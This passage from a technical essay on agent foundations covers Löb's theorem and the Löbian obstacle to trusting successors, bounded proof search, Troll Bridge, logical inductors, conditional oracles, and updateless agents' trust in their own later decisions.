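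We can add a new symbol to the language that means "is a true sentence of arithmetic". The richer language can describe the agent, but the oracle answers only questions in the original language. A second oracle could cover the richer language, but describing an agent that used it would require a still richer language, which the second oracle wouldn't cover. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* describes Tarski's approach as a hierarchy in which each truth predicate applies only to sentences whose truth predicates are lower.

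The agent could instead return to searching for proofs, now in the richer language and with every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. It would then win any bet on a consistency statement of arithmetic. But the three derivability conditions still hold for this theory, so the theory does not prove its own consistency. A universe that can express that consistency in the richer language can include a bet on it.

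### Theories too weak for Gödel's theorem

Another approach is to weaken the theory. The second incompleteness theorem needs a certain amount of arithmetic, and Willard has constructed theories that are consistent and have an axiom stating their own consistency. These theories can express "x times y equals z", but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. For any extension of PA, Willard constructs a theory of this kind that proves counterparts of all the extension's theorems of the form "every number passes this test".

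Willard's axioms are self-referential and somewhat artificial. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, gives a more natural example, a theory in which no axiom refers to itself. The theory proves that each individual finite number exists, but not that every number has a successor. Some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Pakhomov cites Pavel Pudlák's theorem that a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it includes Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction.

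Some of Willard's theories keep addition as well as successor, but they prove their own consistency only for a restricted method of proof called semantic tableau. This method yields the same theorems as the ordinary one, though its proofs can be much longer, and the theory cannot prove that the two methods agree. Willard shows that if the law of excluded middle ("φ or not φ") becomes an axiom of the proof method instead of being derived within it, some proofs become shorter, and the theory's statement of its own consistency makes the theory inconsistent.

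A proof-based agent would gain little from such a theory. If the universe's bet were about ordinary proofs, the agent would again have no direct proof that the theory is consistent in the relevant sense. The agent would also lose much of its ability to reason about programs. For example, it couldn't prove that a program that multiplies its inputs always finishes, because it couldn't prove that every two numbers have a product.

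There is also a dispute about what the weak theories prove. Franks (2005), in *The metamathematics of very weak arithmetics*, argues that a formula expresses consistency within a theory only if the theory can prove the basic facts about proofs that give the formula this meaning. Robinson arithmetic cannot, so on Franks's view we can infer little about whether it can prove its own consistency, even from its failure to prove the formula. An agent needs some of the same facts to connect the consistency formula to what the universe's code does with the oracle's answer.

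### Trusting a successor

The gap between "PA proves it" and "it is true" also appears when an agent decides whether to delegate its choices. Suppose an agent that uses PA may build a successor that also uses PA and takes the first action it can prove safe. Of the two available actions, action 1 is unsafe, action 2 is safe, and PA can prove both facts.

```
def successor():
    for b in [1, 2]:
        if Provable("action b is safe"):
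            return b
    return 0        # do nothing
```

The successor takes action 2, but PA cannot prove that the successor will take a safe action, because at rank 0 "action 1 is safe" counts as provable and the successor takes action 1. The first agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even in a case this simple. PA+1 proves that the successor takes action 2.

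In general, the first agent knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To conclude that the action will be safe, it needs □φ → φ for each sentence φ of the form "action b is safe". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves φ. The first agent would have to check every action that the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who analysed this problem in 2013, called it the Löbian obstacle. They also held that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do, a requirement that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss in *Understanding Trust* as the Vingean Principle. (Their own results concern agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply.)

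*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) stresses that an agent delegating to a successor must affirm in advance that every judgement the successor might make is correct, which is more than approving a single decision. An agent that wants to rewrite its own code must do the same for its rewritten self, yet it cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

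Stronger axioms help, but only for a limited number of successors. Suppose "action b is safe" is a claim that a finite check would refute if it were false. A PA proof of the claim would then make PA inconsistent if the claim were false, and PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. So an agent with PA+1 can trust a successor with PA. An agent with PA+5 can start a line of five successors, each using a theory one level weaker than its predecessor's, but the last agent has only PA and cannot trust a successor that also uses PA.

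Two agents cannot get around this by proving each other's theories consistent. Suppose theory S proves that T is consistent and T proves that S is. If S were inconsistent, T could verify the contradiction, and since T also proves that S is consistent, T would be inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in S, which proves that T is consistent, so S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is therefore inconsistent.

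An endless line of successors is possible in principle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true, but these theories also prove falsehoods. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructed a sequence whose theories are all sound, but each proves only that the next is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, consider 2-consistency, a stronger condition that also excludes certain false theorems. But no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories that are all 2-consistent and each prove that the next one is 2-consistent.

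## Does limiting the length of proofs help?

The agents so far use a provability oracle, which nobody can build. A real program has to stop searching at some point, as Slepnev's 2010 agent did. Let Provable(φ, n) return yes if PA proves φ in at most n characters, and no otherwise. A program can compute this by writing out every string of up to n characters and checking whether it is a proof of φ. With 50 symbols and n = 100 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings, so the search is finite but would take too long to run in practice.

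### A contradiction too long to find

This search is a finite calculation on ordinary numbers, so it has the same result in every model of PA. An inconsistent world contains a "proof" of 0=1, but its length in characters is greater than any ordinary number, so the search never reaches it. It matters that the limit applies to characters rather than lines, because only finitely many strings have at most n characters, while a line can be any length, so there are infinitely many ten-line proofs.

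An agent with a proof-length limit therefore takes the same action at every rank. Suppose that in the consistency bet the universe still queries the unlimited oracle about whether PA proves 0=1, and that the limit n is large enough for the agent to find the easy proof of A=2 → U=5.

| Best-first agent: action, utility | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, action 1 first | 1, 0 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
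| Oracle, action 2 first | 2, 5 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Limit n, either order | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

If the limited agent found a proof of A=1 → U=10, it would take action 1 in every model, including the inconsistent worlds, where action 1 pays 0. The implication would then be false in those worlds, so it could not have had a proof. The limit has actually made things worse, since an agent with an oracle could win 10 by asking about action 2 first. (An agent whose limit is too small for any proof at all takes action 1 by default and also wins 10.)

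### A bet with its own limit

The comparison is a little unfair because the agent has a limit on proof length and the universe does not. Suppose the universe has one too, so that action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves 0=1 in at most m characters. For each particular m, PA proves the sentence Con(m), "PA has no proof of 0=1 with at most m characters", because only finitely many strings need checking. The agent can therefore get the 10 if its own limit is large enough for it to find a proof of Con(m).

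A proof of Con(m) that checked every string separately would be exponentially long. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives much tighter bounds on the shortest proof. Pavel Pudlák showed that its length is at most polynomial in m, and Harvey Friedman showed that it is at least m^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0. The polynomial proof avoids checking every string by defining truth for short sentences and showing that short proofs lead only to true ones.

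So an agent whose limit n is a sufficiently high power of m takes action 1 and receives 10. If instead m is a sufficiently high power of n, the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. In that case it cannot find a proof that action 1 yields 10, because PA could then verify the search and derive Con(m) in fewer characters than Friedman's bound allows. Between these cases, the result depends on unknown proof lengths. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe it as an open problem whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters. Raising the limit helps this agent in the same way that a stronger axiom helped the agent with an oracle, but a universe can again require slightly more than the agent has.

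Inconsistent worlds also matter for statements about all limits at once. In the original bet, PA proves for each sufficiently large n that the agent with limit n takes action 2, but it does not prove the general statement "for every sufficiently large n, the agent with limit n takes action 2". In an inconsistent world, "every n" includes nonstandard elements, some of them large enough for the search to reach the "proof" of 0=1. With such a limit, the agent takes action 1 if it checks action 1 first.

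If PA had a single proof that Con(m) holds for every m, it could prove each instance in about log m characters, since we would only have to write down the chosen m. This would contradict Friedman's bound, which says that a proof of Con(m) needs at least m^ε characters, because log m is less than m^ε for large m. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses this argument to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Friedman's bound. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) calls this route unnatural, but suggests that the bound could count as a finite version of Gödel's theorem because it implies the theorem.

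### Everything about the other action is provable

PA can prove what a limited agent does by tracing its computation, so it also disproves that the agent takes any other action. It therefore proves every implication that assumes the agent takes one of those other actions, including both A=1 → U=10 and A=1 → U=0 in the consistency bet. With an oracle, we could sometimes tell a sensible implication from a spurious one by checking which one PA proves. For a limited agent, PA proves both when the action is not taken, so only the lengths of their proofs can distinguish them.

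In 2015 Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if PA proves φ → ψ much more briefly than it proves φ → ¬ψ, then ψ really is what would happen if φ were true. He deliberately kept the conjecture informal and did not define "much" or "really". It has some appeal because a proof that taking the five yields five dollars needs only a few lines of the universe's code, while a proof that taking it yields a million must first establish that the agent won't take it, which may mean going through the agent's whole search.

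Sam Eisenstat's counterexample, a version of the consistency bet, still works if the agent's one question is whether PA proves A=1 → U=10 in at most n characters. PA proves A=1 → U=0 by the same argument as before. The proof only needs what would follow if the search succeeded, so it doesn't run the search, and n enters it as a numeral. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the proof's length as order log n. The numeral has 20 binary digits if n is a million and 40 if n is a trillion.

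Every proof of A=1 → U=10, on the other hand, has more than n characters. If a shorter one existed, the agent would find it and take action 1, PA could verify this, and PA would then prove U=10 and with it Con(PA). A proof does exist beyond the limit, because PA can run the search, see it fail and conclude that A=1 is false. (It need not be exponentially long. A proof within the limit would lead to a contradiction in PA of length at most some power of n, and PA can rule that out in polynomially many characters.)

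By Garrabrant's standard, action 1 would really have yielded 0, and the result becomes more lopsided as the agent searches harder. The short proof works backwards from the action to the search that caused it.

### A second attempt with proof lengths

*Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by changing the axioms before measuring. The post takes PA+N for a large N, adds the false axiom that the agent takes the action in question, and lets d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from these axioms. The axioms contradict each other, so every sentence has a proof, and each sentence gets the value

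d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If the shortest proof of φ has 1,000 characters and the shortest proof of ¬φ has 9,000, φ gets the value 0.9. In the original consistency bet with an unlimited search, the axioms A=1 and Con(PA) give U=10 almost at once. Proving U=0 from them takes longer because it requires finding the contradiction through the second incompleteness theorem. According to the post, U=10 should therefore score near 1, which is the intuitive answer.

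A reader pointed out that the contradiction is much easier to find if the second incompleteness theorem is already among the starting axioms. Mathematicians routinely add useful theorems to the results they start from, and it would be odd if doing so changed what would have happened.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version that adds the soundness of PA instead of its consistency. The counterexample replaces "PA is consistent" in the bet with an unrelated sentence X that has no short proof or refutation. Action 1 pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and the agent takes action 1 only if it finds a short proof that doing so pays 10. If A=1, the agent must have found such a proof, and since PA is sound, U=10. This argument is short whether X is true or false, so the formula favours 10 even when X is false and action 1 would have paid nothing.

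One reader at first accepted that verdict: if the agent takes action 1, X must have had a short proof. The reader then noticed that this kind of backward inference had made the original conjecture fail, but was reluctant to give it up entirely, because an agent needs some inferences of this kind to recognise other programs that decide as it does. The post now carries a note that its conjecture fails. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, still uses proof lengths to assign graded values to what happens in impossible worlds.

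### Löb's theorem with a budget

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length. This is surprising because the theorem seems to need proofs about proofs about proofs, which might be expected to exceed a fixed limit. Write □ₙφ for "PA proves φ in at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "the agent with limit k takes the five". Suppose PA proves, for all k at once, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and PA proves this too.

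How fast the budget f(k) must grow depends on how many characters PA needs to check a proof. Let E(x) be a number of characters that always suffices to prove "φ has a proof of x characters" when φ does have one. Then f(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of E(c log k), for each constant c, and PA must be able to prove the comparisons that the argument uses. Numerals must also be written in binary or a similarly compact notation, so that writing k takes about log k characters.

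The proof follows the earlier one for Löb's theorem, but also counts the characters used. Let g(k) grow faster than any multiple of log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S(k) equivalent to "if PA proves S(k) in g(k) characters, then p(k)".

| Step | Characters |
|---|---|
| 1. Suppose S(k) has a proof | g(k) |
| 2. PA can prove that this proof exists | E(g(k)) |
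| 3. Together these give a proof of p(k) | g(k) + E(g(k)) + a multiple of log k |
| 4. That is less than f(k), so p(k) is true by assumption | |
| 5. Steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof of S(k) for all large k | a fixed number |
| 6. Inserting a particular k gives a proof of S(k) | a multiple of log k |

For large k, the proof length in step 6 is less than g(k), so the supposition in step 1 is true and p(k) follows. There is no regress, because the single proof in step 5 covers every k.

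If E grew exponentially, E(c log k) would be a power of k, and a search up to k characters might not be enough. Critch guessed that E is roughly linear for practical proof systems. Duclaux and colleagues proved that E is at most polynomial for a specific version of PA, and checked the bounded Löb theorem in Lean. With a polynomial E, a limit of k characters is enough for large enough k, since any power of log k is eventually far smaller than k. It is still unknown how large k must be before two FairBots with limit k cooperate, and Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*.

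They do cooperate when the length limit is above some threshold, which surprised Critch's colleagues. Dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists either guessed that both searches would end without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Critch concludes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that infinite computing power does not cause such behaviour.

Limiting the length of proofs also doesn't remove the bad consequences of Löb's theorem. Consider the agent in the five-and-ten problem that records one utility for each bill, checking 5 first for the five and 0 first for the ten, and suppose it searches only proofs of at most k characters. If PA proves in k/2 characters that the agent takes the five, a few more lines prove that taking the ten yields 0. For large k this longer proof is still within the limit, so the agent records 5 for the five and 0 for the ten,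 and takes the five. PA can prove all this for every large k, so by Critch's theorem the agent does take the five, and it does the same in all inconsistent worlds.

### Proving that a search failed

Critch's theorem deals with searches that succeed, which produce a proof that PA can check. A failed search produces no such proof, and Duclaux and colleagues use a contrary program to show that proving the failure can take more characters than the search's limit allows. In the terms used here, the program looks for a proof of at most n characters that it returns 2. If it finds one it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 2. A proof within the limit would therefore prove something false, so the search fails and the program returns 2. PA can prove that the program returns 2, but only with a proof longer than n characters.

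PrudentBot runs into the same difficulty. To test how its opponent treats DefectBot, it may have to prove that a search fails, and the oracle version used PA+1 for this. When proof lengths are limited, there is, as Duclaux and colleagues put it, "only a larger budget", and a larger budget for one search means the other player needs more computation to verify the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists as open problems whether a bounded PrudentBot exists and, more broadly, whether all of the logic GL has a bounded counterpart.

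### A chicken rule for short proofs

With a limited search, the chicken rule can make proofs that the agent does not take the rejected actions long, but it cannot prevent them. For each action a, the agent searches all proofs of up to M characters. If it finds a proof of A≠a, it takes a at once. Otherwise it records the utility u from the shortest proof of a statement of the form A=a → U=u. After checking every action, it takes the one with the highest recorded utility.

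No action then has a refutation of M characters or fewer. If one did, the agent would take an action that PA refutes. PA could also prove that the agent takes that action, because the whole search is a finite calculation, so PA would be inconsistent. This argument only requires PA to be consistent, whereas the oracle version of the rule required PA to be sound.

If every refutation of an action is long, every proof of a wrong implication about that action must be long too. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the obvious proof that the ten yields 10 takes 1,000 characters, M is 10,000, and joining two proofs into a refutation adds 200 characters. Joining a proof that the ten yields 0 to the obvious proof would refute A=10, so the proof that it yields 0 must have more than 8,800 characters. The agent therefore finds the obvious proof first and records 10. This is close to what Garrabrant hoped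 for, except that the agent's own code now enforces the difference in length.

The designer has to set M well above the length of the sensible proof, even though nobody may have found that proof yet. In Slepnev's universe with a long calculation before the payout, the sensible proof might need a million characters, in which case setting M to 10,000 does not guarantee which implication comes first.

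The rule also doesn't help in the consistency bet when the universe consults the unlimited oracle. The two-case argument from Troll Bridge applies with a small change. If the agent takes action 1, it found either a refutation of action 1 or a proof that action 1 pays at least as much as action 2. PA can show that either discovery would imply that PA is inconsistent, so PA proves that action 1 pays 0. This proof also has a length of order log M, so the agent finds it easily, takes action 2 and receives 5.

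## Can the agent give the inconsistent worlds a small probability?

A single inconsistent world can rule out a proof, so a proof-based agent cannot dismiss such worlds as unlikely. An agent with degrees of belief seems better off, because it could give the inconsistent worlds a tiny probability and accept the risk.

In Troll Bridge, a safe crossing pays 10, an explosion −10 and staying off 0. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that PA is inconsistent and the troll will act, whether or not it crosses. Crossing is then worth

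0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−10) = 9.99998.

The agent should cross, and this would change only if the loss from the explosion were about ten million or more. But the calculation assumes that the probability of inconsistency does not depend on the agent's choice.

### A bridge for an agent with probabilities

*Troll Bridge* includes a version of the problem for an agent whose beliefs respect logic. The agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. To keep the example simple, suppose it gives every other sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The agent follows three steps:

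1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(not cross) = 0, stay off.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay off if there is a tie.

The expected utility of an action in step 3 is conditional, meaning that the agent averages the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action. For example, the probability of an explosion given crossing is P(explosion and cross) divided by P(cross). This is undefined if P(cross) is 0, so the first two steps apply a chicken rule to ensure that P(cross) is never 0.

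The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of step 1. PA can then reason as follows:

| Line | Inside PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A=cross → U=−10) | First assumption |
| 2 | A=cross | Second assumption |
| 3 | Either step 1 applied or crossing had the higher expected utility | Line 2 and the agent's code |
| 4 | Crossing did not have the higher expected utility | By line 1 it was worth −10, and staying off is worth 0 |
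| 5 | Step 1 applied, so U=−10 | Lines 3 and 4, and the troll's rule |
| 6 | □(A=cross → U=−10) → (A=cross → U=−10) | Lines 1 to 5, with the assumptions discharged |
| 7 | A=cross → U=−10 | Line 6 and Löb's theorem |

The agent assigns probability 1 to line 7. It also assigns a positive probability to crossing, because the chicken rule prevents PA from proving that the agent doesn't cross. The expected utility of crossing is therefore exactly −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

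### Where the small probability goes

P(cross) = 0 means that PA refutes crossing. At rank 0, PA counts as refuting everything, so P(cross) = 0 holds there, which explains what happened to the one-in-a-million chance.

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is P(cross) = 0? | yes | no | no |
| Is P(not cross) = 0? | yes | yes | no |
| Action | crosses | stays off | stays off |
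| Utility | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses only in the inconsistent worlds, so PA proves that "the agent crosses" and "PA is inconsistent" are equivalent. An agent that respects logic must give both sentences the same probability:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 0 | 0.000001 |
| The agent stays off | 0.999999 | 0 |

The probability of inconsistency given crossing is 0.000001 divided by 0.000001, which is 1. If the agent thought inconsistency a million times less likely, the answer would still be 1. Demski points out that the agent would stay off the bridge even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001, because it is certain of the explosion if it crosses, and any loss is worse than the 0 it gets for staying off. The first calculation gave 9.99998 because it used the probability of inconsistency before conditioning on the action.

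Small changes to the agent do not help. Demski suggests that the troll could also punish the agent for crossing in a tie, but the troll doesn't need to, because −10 and 0 never tie. If the agent checks step 2 before step 1, it crosses at rank 1 instead of rank 0. PA is consistent at rank 1, but P(cross) is 0, so the troll still blows up the bridge. This troll uses the condition from Fallenstein's penalty problem, which also defeats the agent whichever step it checks first.

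The agent also needs the chicken rule. If step 1 made the agent stay off, it would stay off at every rank, even if there were no troll. Demski calls this a catch-22 because the rule that prevents spurious proofs also makes the bridge argument possible.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Step 1 requires the agent to know whether P(cross) is exactly 0. This is difficult if the agent's beliefs also cover its own probabilities. Suppose an agent always knows its exact probabilities and crosses if and only if P(cross) = 0. If P(cross) is 0, the agent can infer that it will cross, so P(cross) should be 1. If P(cross) is positive, the agent can infer that it will stay off, so P(cross) should be 0.

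In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others avoided such paradoxes with a framework in which an agent knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Benson-Tilsen remarks that in this framework, a rule to take any action that has probability 0 may only make the action's probability infinitesimal, which means positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Nonstandard models of arithmetic contain such fractions, for example 1/c, where c is larger than every ordinary number.

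An infinitesimal probability satisfies the rule because it is not 0, but it may be useless for making decisions. If the agent's probabilities are ordinary numbers, the infinitesimal rounds to 0. Calculating the expected utility of crossing then still requires dividing 0 by 0, and the agent could believe anything about the result.

### Would a less capable reasoner escape?

No real agent knows every consequence of PA. A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that an agent uncertain about logic can cross without a proof if the expected payoff is high enough. If a rule of thumb gives the bridge a 99% chance of holding, crossing has an expected payoff of 9.8. Demski replied that this uncertainty lasts only until the agent finds the proof that crossing is bad. The argument works only if the agent believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one.

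Another objection concerned the meaning of □. If □φ means that PA proves φ, the agent may not have seen the proof, so line 4 fails. If it means that the agent's own limited search finds a proof, line 4 holds, but Löb's theorem does not obviously apply. Demski chose the second reading and pointed to Critch's bounded version of the theorem, but conceded that the argument then needs further assumptions, because a limited search may miss the right proof.

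A different reader proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. But the proof is short, so an agent that stops early enough to miss it may not yet have sensible beliefs about anything else. The reader also suggested that the agent could return to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof. Demski answered with a case where someone rewards one particular action and punishes all others, but only if the agent works out the scheme. An agent that works it out and then erases the discovery no longer knows which action to take, and still gets punished.

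### Learning by crossing

Many learning systems *explore*, meaning they take a random action in a small share of rounds. An agent that explores could apparently discover that the bridge is safe by crossing it a few times. Demski sees exploration as a relative of the chicken rule, because both make the agent take actions it would otherwise reject. The troll for an exploring agent blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

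A simple learner tracks only the average reward for each action and does no logical reasoning. In 1% of rounds it explores, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. If it crosses in all other rounds, it receives 10 in those 99% of rounds and −10 in the 0.5% when it crosses while exploring. Crossing then earns about 9.9 on average, so the learner keeps crossing. If it stays off the bridge in all other rounds, it crosses only when exploring and earns −10 each time, so it keeps staying off.

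Demski does not count this as a real Troll Bridge, because a learner that starts out optimistic crosses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski says that a real Troll Bridge must stop the agent from crossing, whatever its initial beliefs, and that there must still be a sense in which the agent could cross safely.

An agent that believes proofs can't rely on optimism. Suppose PA proves that crossing in a certain round yields −10, and the agent crosses in that round anyway. It knew that staying off was better, so it must have been exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. This argument works in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then crosses only when it explores, and each time the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets the −10 that PA proved it would.

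### Beliefs as market prices

No program can compute probabilities that respect all of logic. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, describes beliefs that gradually approach this ideal. The beliefs are prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day a theorem prover adds new proofs, and small programs trade the shares. The market is a logical inductor if no trading program that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

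An agent that uses these prices can still fail the five-and-ten problem. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes a market version of a spurious proof, in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the ten would turn out badly. The bets are conditional, so they are void if the agent takes the five. The agent believes the prices and takes the five, so the trader never loses money.

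Exploration fixes this, because the agent sometimes takes the ten and the trader has to pay. But exploration can be disastrous if one of the available actions is disastrous. It also leads to the wrong choice when the agent faces a predictor. Garrabrant adds a large reward that the agent receives if a predictor with the same beliefs expects it to take the five. The predictor cannot tell which rounds are exploration, so in those rounds the agent's action changes but the prediction doesn't. The agent learns that taking the ten always earns a little more, so it settles on the ten and loses the large reward.

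A comment under Garrabrant's post proposes another fix for the five-and-ten problem, which is to make the market obey the basic laws of logic and give probability 1 to anything already proved. However, the troll exploits this belief in proofs.

### Does a logical inductor stop crossing?

According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. The post leaves out the argument for this, but Demski had sketched one in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) and noted that it still needed a detailed check.

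In that version, crossing pays 10, or 0 if the agent is exploring, and staying off pays 5. For round n, the agent chooses its policy using the market's prices on an earlier day, f(n). The sketch runs as follows:

1. Suppose that by day f(n) there is a proof that crossing in round n pays 0, and that the agent crosses in that round.
2. If n is sufficiently large, the prices reflect the proof, so the chosen policy is to stay off.
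3. The agent must therefore have been exploring, and crossing pays 0.
4. So for sufficiently large n, if there is such a proof, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, crossing pays 0 in every sufficiently large round.

A slower-growing f delays the result but does not prevent it.

In the comments, Paul Christiano was not convinced and warned that both "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem need great care. He suggested testing the argument on a market where a trader with 90% of the money wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, this trader is ruined at once and the argument works. If prices approach 1 quickly but don't jump there, the argument might fail.

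*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) follows up this exchange with payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying off. It concludes that an agent whose prices jump probably does stop crossing. The standard logical inductor seems to be vulnerable too, because it limits each trader's budget according to how much the trader could still lose. Once a sentence has a proof, buying shares in it carries no risk, so a trader can buy enough to outweigh all the others. The proof then determines the price, as the Löbian argument requires.

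The post proposes a modified market that limits how many shares each trader can move. It also adds a rich trader, the enforcer, that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. This keeps the expected value of crossing above 0.5, so the agent crosses. Nearly every crossing succeeds, so anyone who sells to the enforcer at 51 cents usually has to pay out a dollar. If the enforcer starts with enough money, its opponents should never become rich enough to overpower it, and the agent should keep crossing except when it explores.

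This argument has gaps as well. It assumes that news of failed crossings does not systematically arrive before news of successful ones. It also relies on an unproved version of the gambler's ruin theorem, which would imply that a gambler with bad odds almost never catches up with a much richer opponent. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it with fast-growing bets on settled sentences. According to the post, however, it keeps all the good properties proved for the original.

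Neither Demski's sketch nor the reply is a complete proof, so it is still uncertain what a standard logical inductor does on the bridge. Demski later objected to solutions that weaken the link between proof and belief. Tightening that link improves beliefs by every ordinary standard, since a looser market lets its traders profit without risk, so it would be odd if an agent had to keep this flaw in its beliefs to cross a bridge.

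### Oracles that answer conditional questions

Jessica Taylor directly addressed the problem of dividing by zero in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018), where EDT stands for evidential decision theory. Taylor starts from *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. They avoid liar paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases.

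A reflective oracle does not settle the five-and-ten problem. The agent may always take the ten and believe that taking the five would be terrible, or always take the five and believe the same about the ten. In both cases the false belief is about an action with probability 0, so nothing contradicts it.

Taylor noticed that the bad outcome is unstable. If the agent took the ten with even a one-in-a-billion probability, its expected utility given the ten would be exactly 10. A *conditional oracle* uses this fact. It compares two conditional probabilities, such as the chance of winning given one action and the chance given the other. Taylor first considers random mixtures that give every possible oracle positive probability, so that every action sometimes happens and every comparison is defined. Roughly, an acceptable mixture must be a limit of such mixtures, and its answers must be a limit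 of the correct answers about them.

Taylor proves that an acceptable mixture always exists, and that under any acceptable mixture the agent takes the ten with probability 1. The agent doesn't need to explore, because the tiny probabilities appear only in the definition. This resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where a strategy must still make sense if players occasionally make mistakes.

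Some difficulties remain. The agent chooses among three or more actions through a chain of two-way choices, and according to a correction to the post, it can sometimes get an early choice wrong because it expects to choose badly later. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible.

Taylor also asks whether some version of Troll Bridge defeats this agent. One candidate is a troll that asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to cross, and blows up the bridge if the answer is no and the agent crosses anyway. If the agent always crosses, the answer is yes and it gets a utility of 10. If it always stays off, the answer is no, so crossing by a rare mistake would set off the explosion and staying off looks right. Both outcomes are acceptable by Taylor's definition, so this troll can keep the agent off the bridge but,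 unlike the Löbian argument, does not rule out crossing.

Nobody can build reflective oracles either. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes them as allowing a kind of prophecy, because a program can look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. Demski adds that this makes them a poor basis for a theory of trust, since it is easy to trust someone when you can foresee everything they will do.

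### Trusting a later self

Using probabilities has produced clearer results on trust. The Löbian obstacle limits proof-based agents, but Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over when probability replaces provability. His observation is compatible with the bridge argument, which applies the theorem to PA's proofs and then requires the agent's probabilities to respect those proofs.

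Demski and colleagues build on Armstrong's observation. They define an agent as trusting its later decisions if it does not prefer to modify them. They study two updateless agents, which judge actions by the probabilities they held before making any observations. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy (an action for every possible observation) at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 assumes that the agent's expected utility depends only on how it ends up behaving, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. The agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour and is equally good. The proof takes only a few lines, but we learn little about trust from it, because every decision comes from a single calculation.

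UDT 1.0 is more realistic, but its separate choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 and green only $2, so it chooses red. It would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. One theorem simply assumes that no such coordination problem exists. The main theorem replaces that assumption with five others:

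| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response does not modify the agent further |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a later action is worth the same as not forcing it, given that the agent would take that action anyway |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows its decision rule, but need not know what it will choose |
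| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action it judges best alone is also best in combination with its current choice |
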